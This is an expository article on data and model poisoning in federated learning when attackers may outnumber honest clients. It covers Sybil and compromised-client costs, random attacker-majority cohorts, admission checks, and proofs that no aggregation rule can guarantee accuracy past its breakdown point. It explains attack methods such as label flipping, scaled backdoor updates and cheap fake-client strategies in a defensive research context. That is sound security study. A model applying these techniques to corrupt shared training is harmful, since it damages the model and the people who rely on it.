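# Federated learning when attackers outnumber honest clients: how honest clients are removed and what can prevent it

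## Federated learning, poisoning and the assumption of an honest majority

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, such as a phone or a hospital, is called a client. A client trains the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates from many clients into one change and applies it to the shared model.

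McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google, named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their main example was the phone keyboard. A next-word prediction model learns best from what people actually type, but that includes passwords and private messages. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. In its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Union (2025) describes a brain-tumour project in which no single location had enough data to train on, so the participants trained a shared model without moving their data. Federated learning with very many small clients, such as phones, is called "cross-device", and with a few large ones, such as hospitals, "cross-silo".

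### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients, the cohort, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) $w_t$. Each client $k$ in the cohort then makes several passes over its own $n_k$ examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that lower the model's error on those examples. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. That difference is the update. The server takes a weighted mean, in which clients with more examples count for more:

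$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the cohort and $n$ is the total number of examples its members hold. The server sends the new model to the next cohort, and the cycle repeats.

The cohort in each round can be tiny compared with the population. McMahan and colleagues' largest experiment had more than 500,000 clients, each an author of posts on a social network, and 200 took part in each round. Federated averaging also greatly reduced communication, needing 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when each client computed only a single step.

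### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed so that the server never receives a training example. This is often a legal requirement too, since data-protection law favours moving as little personal data as possible. But it also means that no central authority can validate the data, as Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) observe in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. If an update looks strange, the server cannot inspect the client's dataset to find out why.

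Honest clients' data usually differ in distribution from client to client, because each dataset reflects one person's habits or one hospital's patients. Such data are called non-IID. Textbook methods assume IID (independent and identically distributed) data, where each client's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme non-IID case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by sorting the images by digit and dividing them so that most of the 100 clients held only two digits each. One small network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when every client held a random sample, and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

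Skewed data can also limit the accuracy a model reaches. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) collects published results, including some for CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes. On that benchmark, one type of network reached 66.3% accuracy under moderate skew and 18.5% when each client held just one or two classes or blocks of data. In both cases, 40 of 200 clients joined each round. More important for defence, an honest client that has seen only the digits 3 and 8 will send an update unlike anyone else's.

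### Kinds of poisoning

Since nobody checks the data, a client can corrupt the shared model on purpose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage and sorts such attacks mainly by their aim. An availability attack, which papers on federated learning usually call untargeted, makes the model worse on everything. The operator can usually notice this from ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, so overall accuracy may hardly change.

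Label flipping is the simplest technique. The attacker relabels some training examples, say every airplane as a bird, and then trains as normal. This requires no knowledge of the model or tampering with the software. Tolpegin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, with 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. The attackers relabelled dogs as cats. With 10% of clients attacking, the share of dogs the model recognised fell by about 8 percentage points. With 20% it fell by about 25 points, and with 40% the model recognised no dogs, although its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

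A backdoor is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels added to an image, or something that occurs naturally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Because the model works properly on all other inputs, it passes routine tests. Researchers therefore report ordinary accuracy together with an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted test examples that the final model classifies as the attacker wants.

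Attackers can plant a backdoor through their training data, or they can skip honest training and write the update themselves, which is called model poisoning. How much harm a given number of attackers can do depends a good deal on which method they use. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach a 50% success rate with model poisoning, but 400 with poisoned data. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect.

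### Who can do what

Most research on defences shares one threat model, or set of assumptions about what each side can do. The server honestly follows its own rules. Attackers fully control some of the clients, can send any numbers as updates, know the current model and coordinate with one another. Papers often call such clients Byzantine, a distributed computing term for machines that may behave arbitrarily. Some of these clients may not be real devices. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many false identities, as a prominent form of collusion. The attacker share, β, is the fraction of all clients that attackers control, and the honest share is γ = 1 − β. The server does not know which clients are honest, and often does not know β either.

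Some papers assume stronger or weaker attackers than this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that attackers see every honest update before choosing their own. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, assume that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the training protocol, and do not know what defence the server uses.

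Another assumption is that the server sees each client's update individually. This is undesirable in many real systems, because someone who studies an update can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the client's data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides individual updates by showing the server only their combined total. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, this also helps attackers, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a client. Work on defences tends not to address this problem. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that client weights arrive in plain form and treats secure aggregation as out of scope.

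### Why a plain average fails

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weighted average can withstand even one attacker, and the proof is a single line. Take $N$ clients with equal weights, and let $U$ be whatever change the attacker wants the server to make. The attacker $a$ sends $N U$ minus the sum of everyone else's updates, and the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k + N U - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big) = U$$

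When updates are averaged, a single attacker can cancel out the honest ones. Suppose nine honest clients each send an update of +1 for some parameter, and a tenth client, the attacker, wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends −59, which makes the total −50 and the average −5. If the average is weighted, the attacker only has to send a different number.

The exact formula requires knowledge of the other updates, but real attacks can work without being that precise. In an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trained a backdoored model and scaled up its update so that it would survive averaging and replace the shared model. A single attacker selected for one round brought the backdoor to 100% accuracy.

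One defense is to limit how far any one client can move the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such a limit combined with added noise, and found that it only partly reduced the attack and lowered accuracy on the main task. Attackers also do not need to send large updates. Shome and Eiers (2026) explain in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* that several known attacks keep every malicious update within the normal range of honest updates while still pulling the result in a harmful direction.

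### The honest majority

Researchers responded with aggregation rules that prevent a single client from shifting the result arbitrarily far. One of the simplest takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean. In the example above, the median of nine values of +1 and one of −59 is +1, so the attacker's value has no effect. As long as more than half of the values are honest, the median lies between two honest values, however extreme the others are.

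If six of the ten clients are attackers who all send −5, the median is −5 whatever the four honest clients send. The attackers do not need to send extreme values.

More elaborate rules share this dependence. Filters discard suspicious updates before combining the rest. Krum, a filter introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. Reputation systems keep a running score of how often each client's updates were accepted, and use it to weight clients or ban them. All of these methods compare updates with some standard of what is normal, and most of them derive that standard from the bulk of the updates they receive.

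So most of these defences assume that a majority of clients are honest, and recent papers state this explicitly. Shome and Eiers do so most openly. Their defence, CRAFT, compresses each update, measures what the compression loses, and assigns a client less trust the further its measurements lie from the region where most clients fall. CRAFT requires attackers to make up strictly less than half of the clients. Shome and Eiers add that any defence relying on majority structure needs the same condition, because attackers who form a majority "can define the dominant behavior observed by the server". Wehbi and colleagues, whose SCRUB-FL method removes backdoors after training, also require the attackers' share to be below half (β < 0.5) and call this "a standard and widely adopted assumption".

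The exact bound varies a little. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* allows up to half of the clients to be attackers, and at exactly half there is no honest majority. Krum is stricter, since its guarantee for $f$ attackers among $n$ clients holds only if $2f + 2 < n$. This is why *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors with 20 clients, stops at 8 attackers, although 9 would still be a minority. The bound must also hold in each round's cohort, not just in the whole population of clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) states that attackers who sit out a round do no harm in it, but that a round is unsafe whenever attackers make up too large a share of the participating clients for the rule in use.

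Experiments tend to keep attackers in the minority. CRAFT was tested with 9 attackers among 25 clients, or 36%, and SCRUB-FL with at most 40%. These are hard tests by the standards of the field, but they do not measure how either method performs when β is above one half.

### Rejection, removal and honest exclusion

A client whose update is rejected by a filter can take part again in the next round, while a client that is removed is banned from later rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues proposed removal, with the server using clients' updates to tell attackers from honest clients and then blocking the attackers. The two groups separated clearly in their tests, but attackers made up 2% to 20% of clients and the data was IID, which makes honest updates resemble one another.

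Honest exclusion is the rejection or removal of honest clients as if they were attackers. It happens to some clients even when most are honest. Wehbi and colleagues list the loss of legitimate updates among the reasons why filtering lowers a model's normal accuracy, and clients with unusual data are the most likely to have their updates rejected. When the majority is honest, the loss is small, and an operator might reasonably accept it to keep attackers out.

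That bargain depends on β staying below one half, but the basic design of federated learning does not enforce this. *FedGuard* (2025) argues that attackers can easily control a large number of devices and that existing defences have clear limitations when the attacker share is high. When the assumption is false, which clients does the server expel, and what does the model learn from the ones that stay?

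## How attackers come to outnumber honest clients

An attacker can gain a majority by inventing clients or by taking over the devices of real ones. The server draws each cohort at random, so attackers who are a minority of all clients can also be the majority of a single cohort by chance. Inventing clients and taking over devices differ greatly in cost, and researchers disagree about whether anyone would pay either cost to attack a large production system.

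### Inventing clients

If anyone can enrol, one party can enrol many times, which is called a Sybil attack. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that this can be as simple as registering several fake clients that all send the same update or slight variations of it.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) made the original argument, which was about peer-to-peer networks. For protection, these networks give the same task to several machines, which only helps if the machines belong to different parties. But other parties appear to a computer on the network only as identities, such as cryptographic keys, and one party can create many keys. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, the computer can consult a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or accept those that existing members vouch for.

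Douceur proved that testing and vouching both have severe limits. A test must require something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at once. It must also be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ identities. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can pass as any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another on the same machine. Vouching fails once the attacker has enough accepted identities to vouch for new ones, because it can then admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions".

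Federated learning has a central server, so it is better placed than a peer-to-peer network to check clients' identities. But the server still needs outside information to check them against, and an app that anyone can install without an account provides none.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* that an attacker can dominate federated averaging without extra identities, by declaring a very large dataset.

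### Taking over real devices

Attackers can instead compromise existing clients through malware, phishing or a security hole in a popular app. They can also rent access to a botnet, a network of devices that someone else has already hijacked.

An attacker needs to compromise fewer clients than they would need to add in a Sybil attack, because each compromised client also leaves one fewer honest client. If there are 100 honest clients, the attacker needs 101 fake clients for a majority, but only 51 compromised devices. Compromised devices also hold real data, which helps the attacker write updates that look plausible and do more damage.

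*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) estimates what an attacker pays for a fake client and for a compromised one. It assumes that a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera or a Wi-Fi router, costs \$1, and that 1% of such devices run the application under attack. A fake client costs \$1 because any device can host it. A compromised client costs \$100 because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one with the application and its data.

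The paper's larger experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,400 clients, and tested attacker shares up to 30%. The first two rows below are the paper's figures, and the last two apply the same prices to attacker shares above one half.

| Attacker share | Fake clients added to 3,400 honest ones | Cost | Clients compromised out of 3,400 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 378 | \$378 | 340 | \$34,000 |
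| 30% | 1,458 | \$1,458 | 1,020 | \$102,000 |
| Just over 50% | 3,401 | \$3,401 | 1,701 | \$170,100 |
| 60% | 5,100 | \$5,100 | 2,040 | \$204,000 |

Fake clients were cheaper than compromised ones but did less damage. When the server took the median of the updates, accuracy was 84.3% without an attack, 74.4% with 30% fakes, which had no real data, and 52.3% with 30% compromised clients. Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to fakes. With 17 compromised clients and 1,433 fakes, the hybrid lowered accuracy to 56.3%. It cost \$1,700, about a sixtieth of the price of the attack that used only compromised clients, and caused most of the same loss in accuracy. By the same cost formula, a hybrid majority with 17 compromised clients would cost \$3,384, slightly less than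 a majority made up only of fakes.

These prices are assumptions chosen to make the comparison concrete, and they leave out the attacker's labour. The assumption that 1% of compromised devices run the application matters most, since compromise would cost only \$10 per client if 10% did. It is also unclear whether anyone could buy 170,100 suitable devices at a dollar each. The estimate for fake clients is more robust, because Mozaffari and colleagues note that one machine can run several emulated phones using free software. However, the cost of a fake majority grows with the number of honest clients, from \$3,401 against 3,400 clients to about a billion dollars against a billion.

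### Majorities by chance

When a server draws $m$ clients at random from a large population, the number of attackers among them follows a binomial distribution. The probability that they form a strict majority is

$$P = \sum_{a=\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1}^{m} \binom{m}{a}\,\beta^a (1-\beta)^{m-a}$$

This gives the following shares of rounds with more attackers than honest clients:

| Cohort size | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
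|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 17% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% | 90% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 2% | 97% |

At β = 0.3 and a cohort of ten, a 5% chance of an attacker majority in each round becomes a 99% chance of at least one in 100 rounds. At β = 0.2, the chance is 47% over 100 rounds and above 99% over 1,000. Some published tests of minority attacks probably include such rounds. Mozaffari and colleagues drew 25 clients per round for 1,000 rounds, so at an attacker share of 30%, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 17 rounds on average.

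A defence's guarantee can also fail before attackers reach a strict majority. Krum's guarantee for a cohort of ten clients covers at most three attackers, and at β = 0.3 a random cohort contains four or more in 35% of rounds.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) present *DROP*, a defence that scores clients over many rounds to deal with this problem. They state that attackers will be the majority in about a third of rounds when β = 0.4 and the cohort is 20. That estimate is too high, as the formula above gives 13%, or 24% if ties count.

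The obvious remedy is a larger cohort. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a size that is large enough to keep attackers below a chosen limit in every one of $T$ rounds with probability $p$. If the limit is one half, the cohort needs to have about

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\tfrac12,\beta)}, \qquad D(\tfrac12,\beta) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2\beta} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2(1-\beta)}$$

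Here $D$ measures how far β is from one half, and it shrinks quickly as β approaches that value. For 1,000 rounds at 99% confidence, the formula gives cohorts of roughly 130 clients at β = 0.3, 560 at β = 0.4 and 2,300 at β = 0.45. Somewhat smaller cohorts may also be safe, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If attackers are the majority of the population, larger cohorts make an honest majority less likely. At β = 0.6, a cohort of ten has an honest majority in 17% of rounds, while a cohort of 100 almost never does.

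Random sampling can make an honest majority likely but cannot guarantee it. The same limit applies to the randomly chosen clients who audit the server in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025). Operators also rarely know β. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *FedVal* (2023) that a filter that discards a fixed number of updates must therefore allow for many more attackers than expected. It then discards more honest updates in ordinary rounds, and clients with unusual data may never contribute to the model.

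The calculation assumes that attackers and honest clients are equally available. Real phones go offline, while an emulator can stay connected all day. If only a tenth of 3,400 honest clients were available at any time, 341 fake clients that were always connected would outnumber them in the pool the server selects from.

### Is an attacker majority realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on poisoning assumes attackers far more powerful than any production system will face. At the time, studies of attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and studies of defences up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who poison data,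 and 0.01% for attackers who write their own updates, because writing updates requires breaking into the device.

Their argument is largely about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about \$25 each, rent a botnet or build one. It would then have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with such access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10% of clients, but would probably also control the server, which would make any filter there useless.

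They also ran experiments at these low shares. On FEMNIST, with plain averaging and no defence, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. With 1% of clients attacking, aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. When attackers wrote their own updates, 0.01% of clients were enough to lower accuracy under plain averaging to 73.4%.

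The argument covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep Sybils out, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before deploying federated learning. Their argument therefore leaves out fake accounts, the easiest way for an attacker to gain a majority. They also study only untargeted attacks, whereas the word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a targeted attack, needed only 0.01% of clients.

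Other researchers are concerned about different systems. Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, accept that nobody can inject fake clients on a large scale into Gboard or Siri. They expect the danger in applications built on third-party software and in training on the users of social networks, where fake accounts are common. *XFED* (2026) similarly argues that emulators and virtual machines let attackers create many fake clients with few resources, but that verification can limit them.

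In a small federation, an attacker needs very few fake identities to gain a majority. Tertulino and colleagues used real patient records to simulate ten hospitals training a model to predict which patients die in hospital. It took only ten fake accounts, called Sybils, to make up half of the participants. The researchers measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. When five Sybils trained on records with flipped labels, taking the median of the updates still gave an AUC of 0.88. With ten Sybils, the AUC fell to 0.19, which means the model mostly ranked survivors above patients who died.

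Shejwalkar and colleagues would reply that hospitals and banks join under contract and have professionally maintained software. That is a good reason to expect few attackers in a closed consortium, but not in one that accepts anyone who registers.

Neither side has measured the attacker share in a deployed system. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits from surveys and discussions with experts, and Mozaffari and colleagues assumed their prices. Very low shares are plausible for a phone platform with a billion users and strong device checks. If 0.1% of clients were attackers, a random cohort of ten would essentially never have an attacker majority. There is much less reason to expect such low shares in a small system with open enrolment, where the honest majority depends on who is allowed to join.

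### Checks at the door

An operator can try to control β before training starts by making identities scarce or expensive. The strictest way is to require verified accounts. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, an authority such as a licensing board checks each hospital and signs a digital credential for it. A program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) accepts updates only from hospitals with valid credentials. In their tests, the program rejected every Sybil, even when Sybils made up 60% of participants, and the AUC stayed at 0.87, the same as without an attack.

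The check added about 1% to training time on a local test network. Fees would come to about \$28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum blockchain, or \$0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Someone also has to vet each hospital, and everyone has to trust the authority, because an attacker who deceives or corrupts it can still get in. Hospitals already hold licences that an authority can check, but phone users do not. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, warn that admission systems which add friction or require an invitation slow adoption. This is a particular problem for training meant to run unnoticed in the background.

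Device attestation requires less of users. The phone's hardware or operating system certifies to the server that the device is genuine and its software unmodified. This rules out simple emulators, so the attacker has to buy real phones. At the \$25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, outnumbering 3,400 honest clients would cost about \$85,000 instead of \$3,401. The operator has to trust the manufacturer, as Douceur observed of an early system that tied identities to keys inside the hardware. The check also excludes honest people whose devices cannot pass it.

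Proof of work requires a client to solve a computational puzzle for each identity, which uses honest clients' electricity and battery life. Douceur's results apply to it directly. The puzzle has to be feasible for the slowest honest phone, so a data centre with the computing power of 3,401 such phones can pass as 3,401 clients. If clients enrol at different times, a single machine can pass as many clients by solving the puzzles one after another. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) describes a less wasteful variant in which the work is training the model, but training on mislabelled data takes as much computation as training on correct data.

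Staking requires each client to put down a deposit instead of solving a puzzle, and the client loses the deposit if the system finds that it misbehaved. Honest clients must also tie up money, and those who cannot afford the deposit may be excluded. The system also needs a way to decide who misbehaved. García-Márquez and colleagues mention one scheme that combines deposits with voting among participants. Attackers who held most of the votes in such a scheme could take honest clients' deposits.

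*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists a milder measure, which is to cap the number of new clients per round. With a cap of ten, 3,401 fake clients would need at least 341 rounds to enrol. That gives the operator time to notice, but honest newcomers have to compete with the fakes for the same places.

These measures verify that a client is a licensed hospital, a genuine phone, or a party that has spent computation or money, but they don't check whether its training examples are correctly labelled. An attacker can flip labels on a genuine phone with unmodified software, and the resulting update will pass all of these checks.

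Tertulino and colleagues also tested this case. They gave valid credentials to all ten hospitals and had the two largest train on flipped labels. With plain averaging, the three runs gave AUCs of 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20. When the server took the median instead, the AUC stayed at 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a minority.

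## Why the updates alone cannot show which group is honest

If attackers get past the enrolment checks and make up half of the clients, the server can use only the updates to work out which clients are honest. No method can do this reliably, because the attackers can send exactly what a different set of honest clients would have sent.

### Two groups that mirror each other

Take ten clients and a single parameter of the model. Clients 1 to 5 send the value 0 and clients 6 to 10 send the value 10. Both values are plausible, and two explanations fit:

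- Clients 1 to 5 are honest, so the right answer is 0. The other five are attackers imitating honest clients whose data call for 10.
- Clients 6 to 10 are honest, so the right answer is 10. The other five are attackers imitating honest clients whose data call for 0.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer $x$ in both. The error is $|x|$ in the first case and $|x - 10|$ in the second. These two errors add up to at least 10, so

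$$\max\big(|x|,\;|x-10|\big) \ge 5$$

An average gives 5, which is wrong by 5 in both cases. A rule that picks one of the groups is right in one case and wrong by 10 in the other. The attackers also choose how far apart the groups are. If they send 1,000 instead of 10, any answer is wrong by at least 500 in one of the cases, so no rule can guarantee a limit on the server's error.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved this for whole models. Each client has a cost function, which measures how badly a model fits that client's data. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to end within ε of the model that best fits the honest clients. The proof needs only one honest client and one attacker. The attacker copies the honest client's cost function, shifts it so that its lowest point is slightly more than 2ε away, and then follows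 the protocol as if the shifted function were its own. The algorithm would have to end within ε of both lowest points, which is impossible. In the example above, a guarantee with ε = 4.9 would require a number between −4.9 and 4.9 that is also between 5.1 and 14.9.

More rounds of training do not help, because the attacker in this proof behaves in every round like an honest client with different data. A reputation score computed only from these messages does not help either. Label flipping comes close to this imitation, since the attacker sends the update that an honest client would send if the false labels were true.

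Liu and colleagues' proof covers only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. But a server that picks a group by tossing a coin does no better in the worst case. The coin's odds are the same in both cases, so their average errors still add up to at least 10. The server would pick the honest group half the time, but the updates would not show when it had.

### When honest clients are a minority

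Suppose that only 20 of 100 clients are honest, so the honest fraction γ is 0.2. The 80 attackers can split into four groups of 20, each imitating a different set of honest clients. The server then receives updates from five groups of equal size, and nothing in the updates shows which group is honest. If the groups send 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, any single value the server chooses could be off by 20 or more, depending on which group is honest. Choosing a group at random finds the honest one with probability 1/5.

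In general, the attackers can make the updates form up to about 1/γ groups, including the honest one. More groups would not help them, because a server that knows γ can dismiss any group too small to contain all the honest clients. Statisticians have studied the same problem as estimating an average from mostly corrupted data. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) describes each cluster's average as an equally valid solution, which makes asking for only one "ill-posed".

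An honest majority helps because two separate groups cannot each contain more than half of the clients. If the server knows that more than half are honest, and honest clients send similar updates, only one group is large enough to be the honest one.

Attackers in the majority can defeat every possible rule by splitting into groups. But if the server follows the largest group, 80 attackers do better to all send the same false value.

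### The breakdown point

An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of attackers at which it can no longer guarantee any accuracy. The argument above shows that no rule can have a breakdown point higher than 1/2. Liu and colleagues state that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any accuracy when at least half of the clients are attackers.

Two earlier papers established what is possible below that limit. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) uses a similar argument about indistinguishable cases to determine when a server can exactly recover the model that best fits the honest clients. It assumes an honest majority because its definitions have no content without one.

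Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that simple rules work at attacker shares below one half when the data are IID. They analysed the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $N$ clients holding $s$ examples each, and under standard assumptions about the model's error, the trimmed mean ends at a distance from the best model of roughly

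$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks as more clients join, but the first does not, so attackers who hold a fixed share of the clients do lasting damage. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In one of their tests, 5% of 40 clients mislabelled handwritten digits, turning each digit $y$ into $9 - y$. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with a plain average, but only to 87.2% with the median.

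Guarantees weaken well before β reaches one half. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measure a rule by a coefficient κ. It limits the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to κ times the variance of the honest updates. Even for the best possible rule, κ cannot be lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{1-2\beta}$$

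This is 0.125 when 10% of clients are attackers, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%.

These figures assume that the server knows β. Chen and colleagues show that if the server prepares for a share $\hat\beta$ that is higher than the true one, the lower limit on κ becomes $\hat\beta/(1-\beta-\hat\beta)$. With 10% attackers, preparing for 45% raises the limit from 0.125 to 1. Preparing for too few attackers is worse, because a trimmed mean that drops too few values can include arbitrarily extreme ones in the average.

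*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that a server using only one round's updates also cannot tell which group is honest when attackers are, by chance, the majority of the clients sampled for that round. Updates from other rounds may help if honest clients are the majority of the whole population, but not if attackers are.

### Why non-IID data lower the breakdown point

So far the honest clients have agreed with one another. Gupta and Vaidya show how much agreement an exact answer requires. With $n$ clients and up to $t$ attackers, any $n - 2t$ honest clients must have data that lead to the same best model as the data of all honest clients together. The number is $n - 2t$ because the server can count on only $n - t$ clients being honest, and any set of that size may include $t$ attackers, leaving $n - 2t$ honest clients.

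With ten clients and four attackers, any two honest clients must therefore be enough to determine the model. In McMahan and colleagues' sorted split of MNIST, most clients held examples of only two digits, so two clients together would usually have examples of at most four of the ten digits.

Exact recovery is a demanding goal, and an operator might settle for an approximate answer. But Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that non-IID data can make even this impossible with attackers well below one half. Their result uses gradients. A client's gradient shows in which direction, and how steeply, the model's error on that client's data rises, and an honest client's update moves the model the opposite way. Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient of honest client $i$ at parameters $w$, let $\bar g(w)$ be the average over honest clients, and let $h$ be the number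 of honest clients. The constants $G$ and $B$ limit how far honest gradients spread around their average, for every $w$:

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\|g_i(w)-\bar g(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g(w)\|^2$$

$G$ allows for differences that remain at the honest clients' best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ allows for differences that grow as the average gradient grows. The breakdown point is

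$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

If $B = 0$, the limit on the fraction of attackers is the usual 1/2. If $B = 1$, it is 1/3, so a server with twice as many honest clients as attackers can guarantee nothing.

Allouah and colleagues give a small example with $B = 1$. Two honest clients fit a model with one parameter, $w$. The first client's gradient is $w$, and the second's is always 0 because its data have no bearing on the parameter. The average gradient is $w/2$, and each client's gradient is $w/2$ away from it, so the spread is as large as the average.

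Adding attackers to an example like this shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are nine clients, three of them attackers. Three clients send updates that pull the parameter towards 0, three send updates that pull it towards 10, and the other three have data that don't affect it. If the attackers are the ones pulling towards 10, the best value for the honest clients is 0. If the attackers are the ones pulling towards 0, it is 10. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any answer is again off by at least 5 in one of them. The three clients whose data don't affect the parameter are honest in both cases, but their updates don't help the server tell the cases apart. If the server takes the median of the updates, a parameter that starts between 0 and 10 stays where it started.

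So attackers only have to match the number of honest clients whose data are relevant to the question. If a fraction $p$ of honest clients have relevant data and send equally large updates, then $B^2 = (1-p)/p$, and attackers who match that group in number make up exactly $1/(2+B^2)$ of all clients.

| $B$ | Honest clients with relevant data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1/2 (50%) |
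| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1/11 (9%) |

If one in ten hospitals in a group treats a rare disease, attackers would need to match only the number of those hospitals to prevent the server from determining what the disease looks like.

Below the breakdown point, non-IID data still raise the error that the server has to accept. Allouah and colleagues proved that the unavoidable error grows in proportion to

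$$\frac{\beta}{1-(2+B^2)\beta}\,G^2$$

With 30% attackers, the fraction in front of $G^2$ is 0.75 if $B = 0$ and 3 if $B = 1$.

They also tested extreme skew, with ten honest clients that each held images of a single MNIST digit and one to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The server first replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours to reduce the differences between honest clients. It then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates). With all four rules, training failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, which here means four or more attackers.

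This supports the claim that an honest majority is not enough, but it does not confirm the exact formula. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate $B$ on this task, and the rules they tested may fail earlier than the best possible rule would.

The breakdown point also describes the worst case, which real attacks may not reach. In another of their experiments, seven honest clients each held a single data point, which is about as skewed as data can be, and three attackers (30% of clients) tried four well-known attacks. The server still learned a good model using the trimmed mean with the same averaging step.

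### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that a server using only the updates cannot compute a single answer that is guaranteed to be accurate. It does not show that every attack by a majority succeeds, since attackers who imitate honest clients poorly may be detected. The proof relies on three conditions, so it does not apply to a defence that changes any of them.

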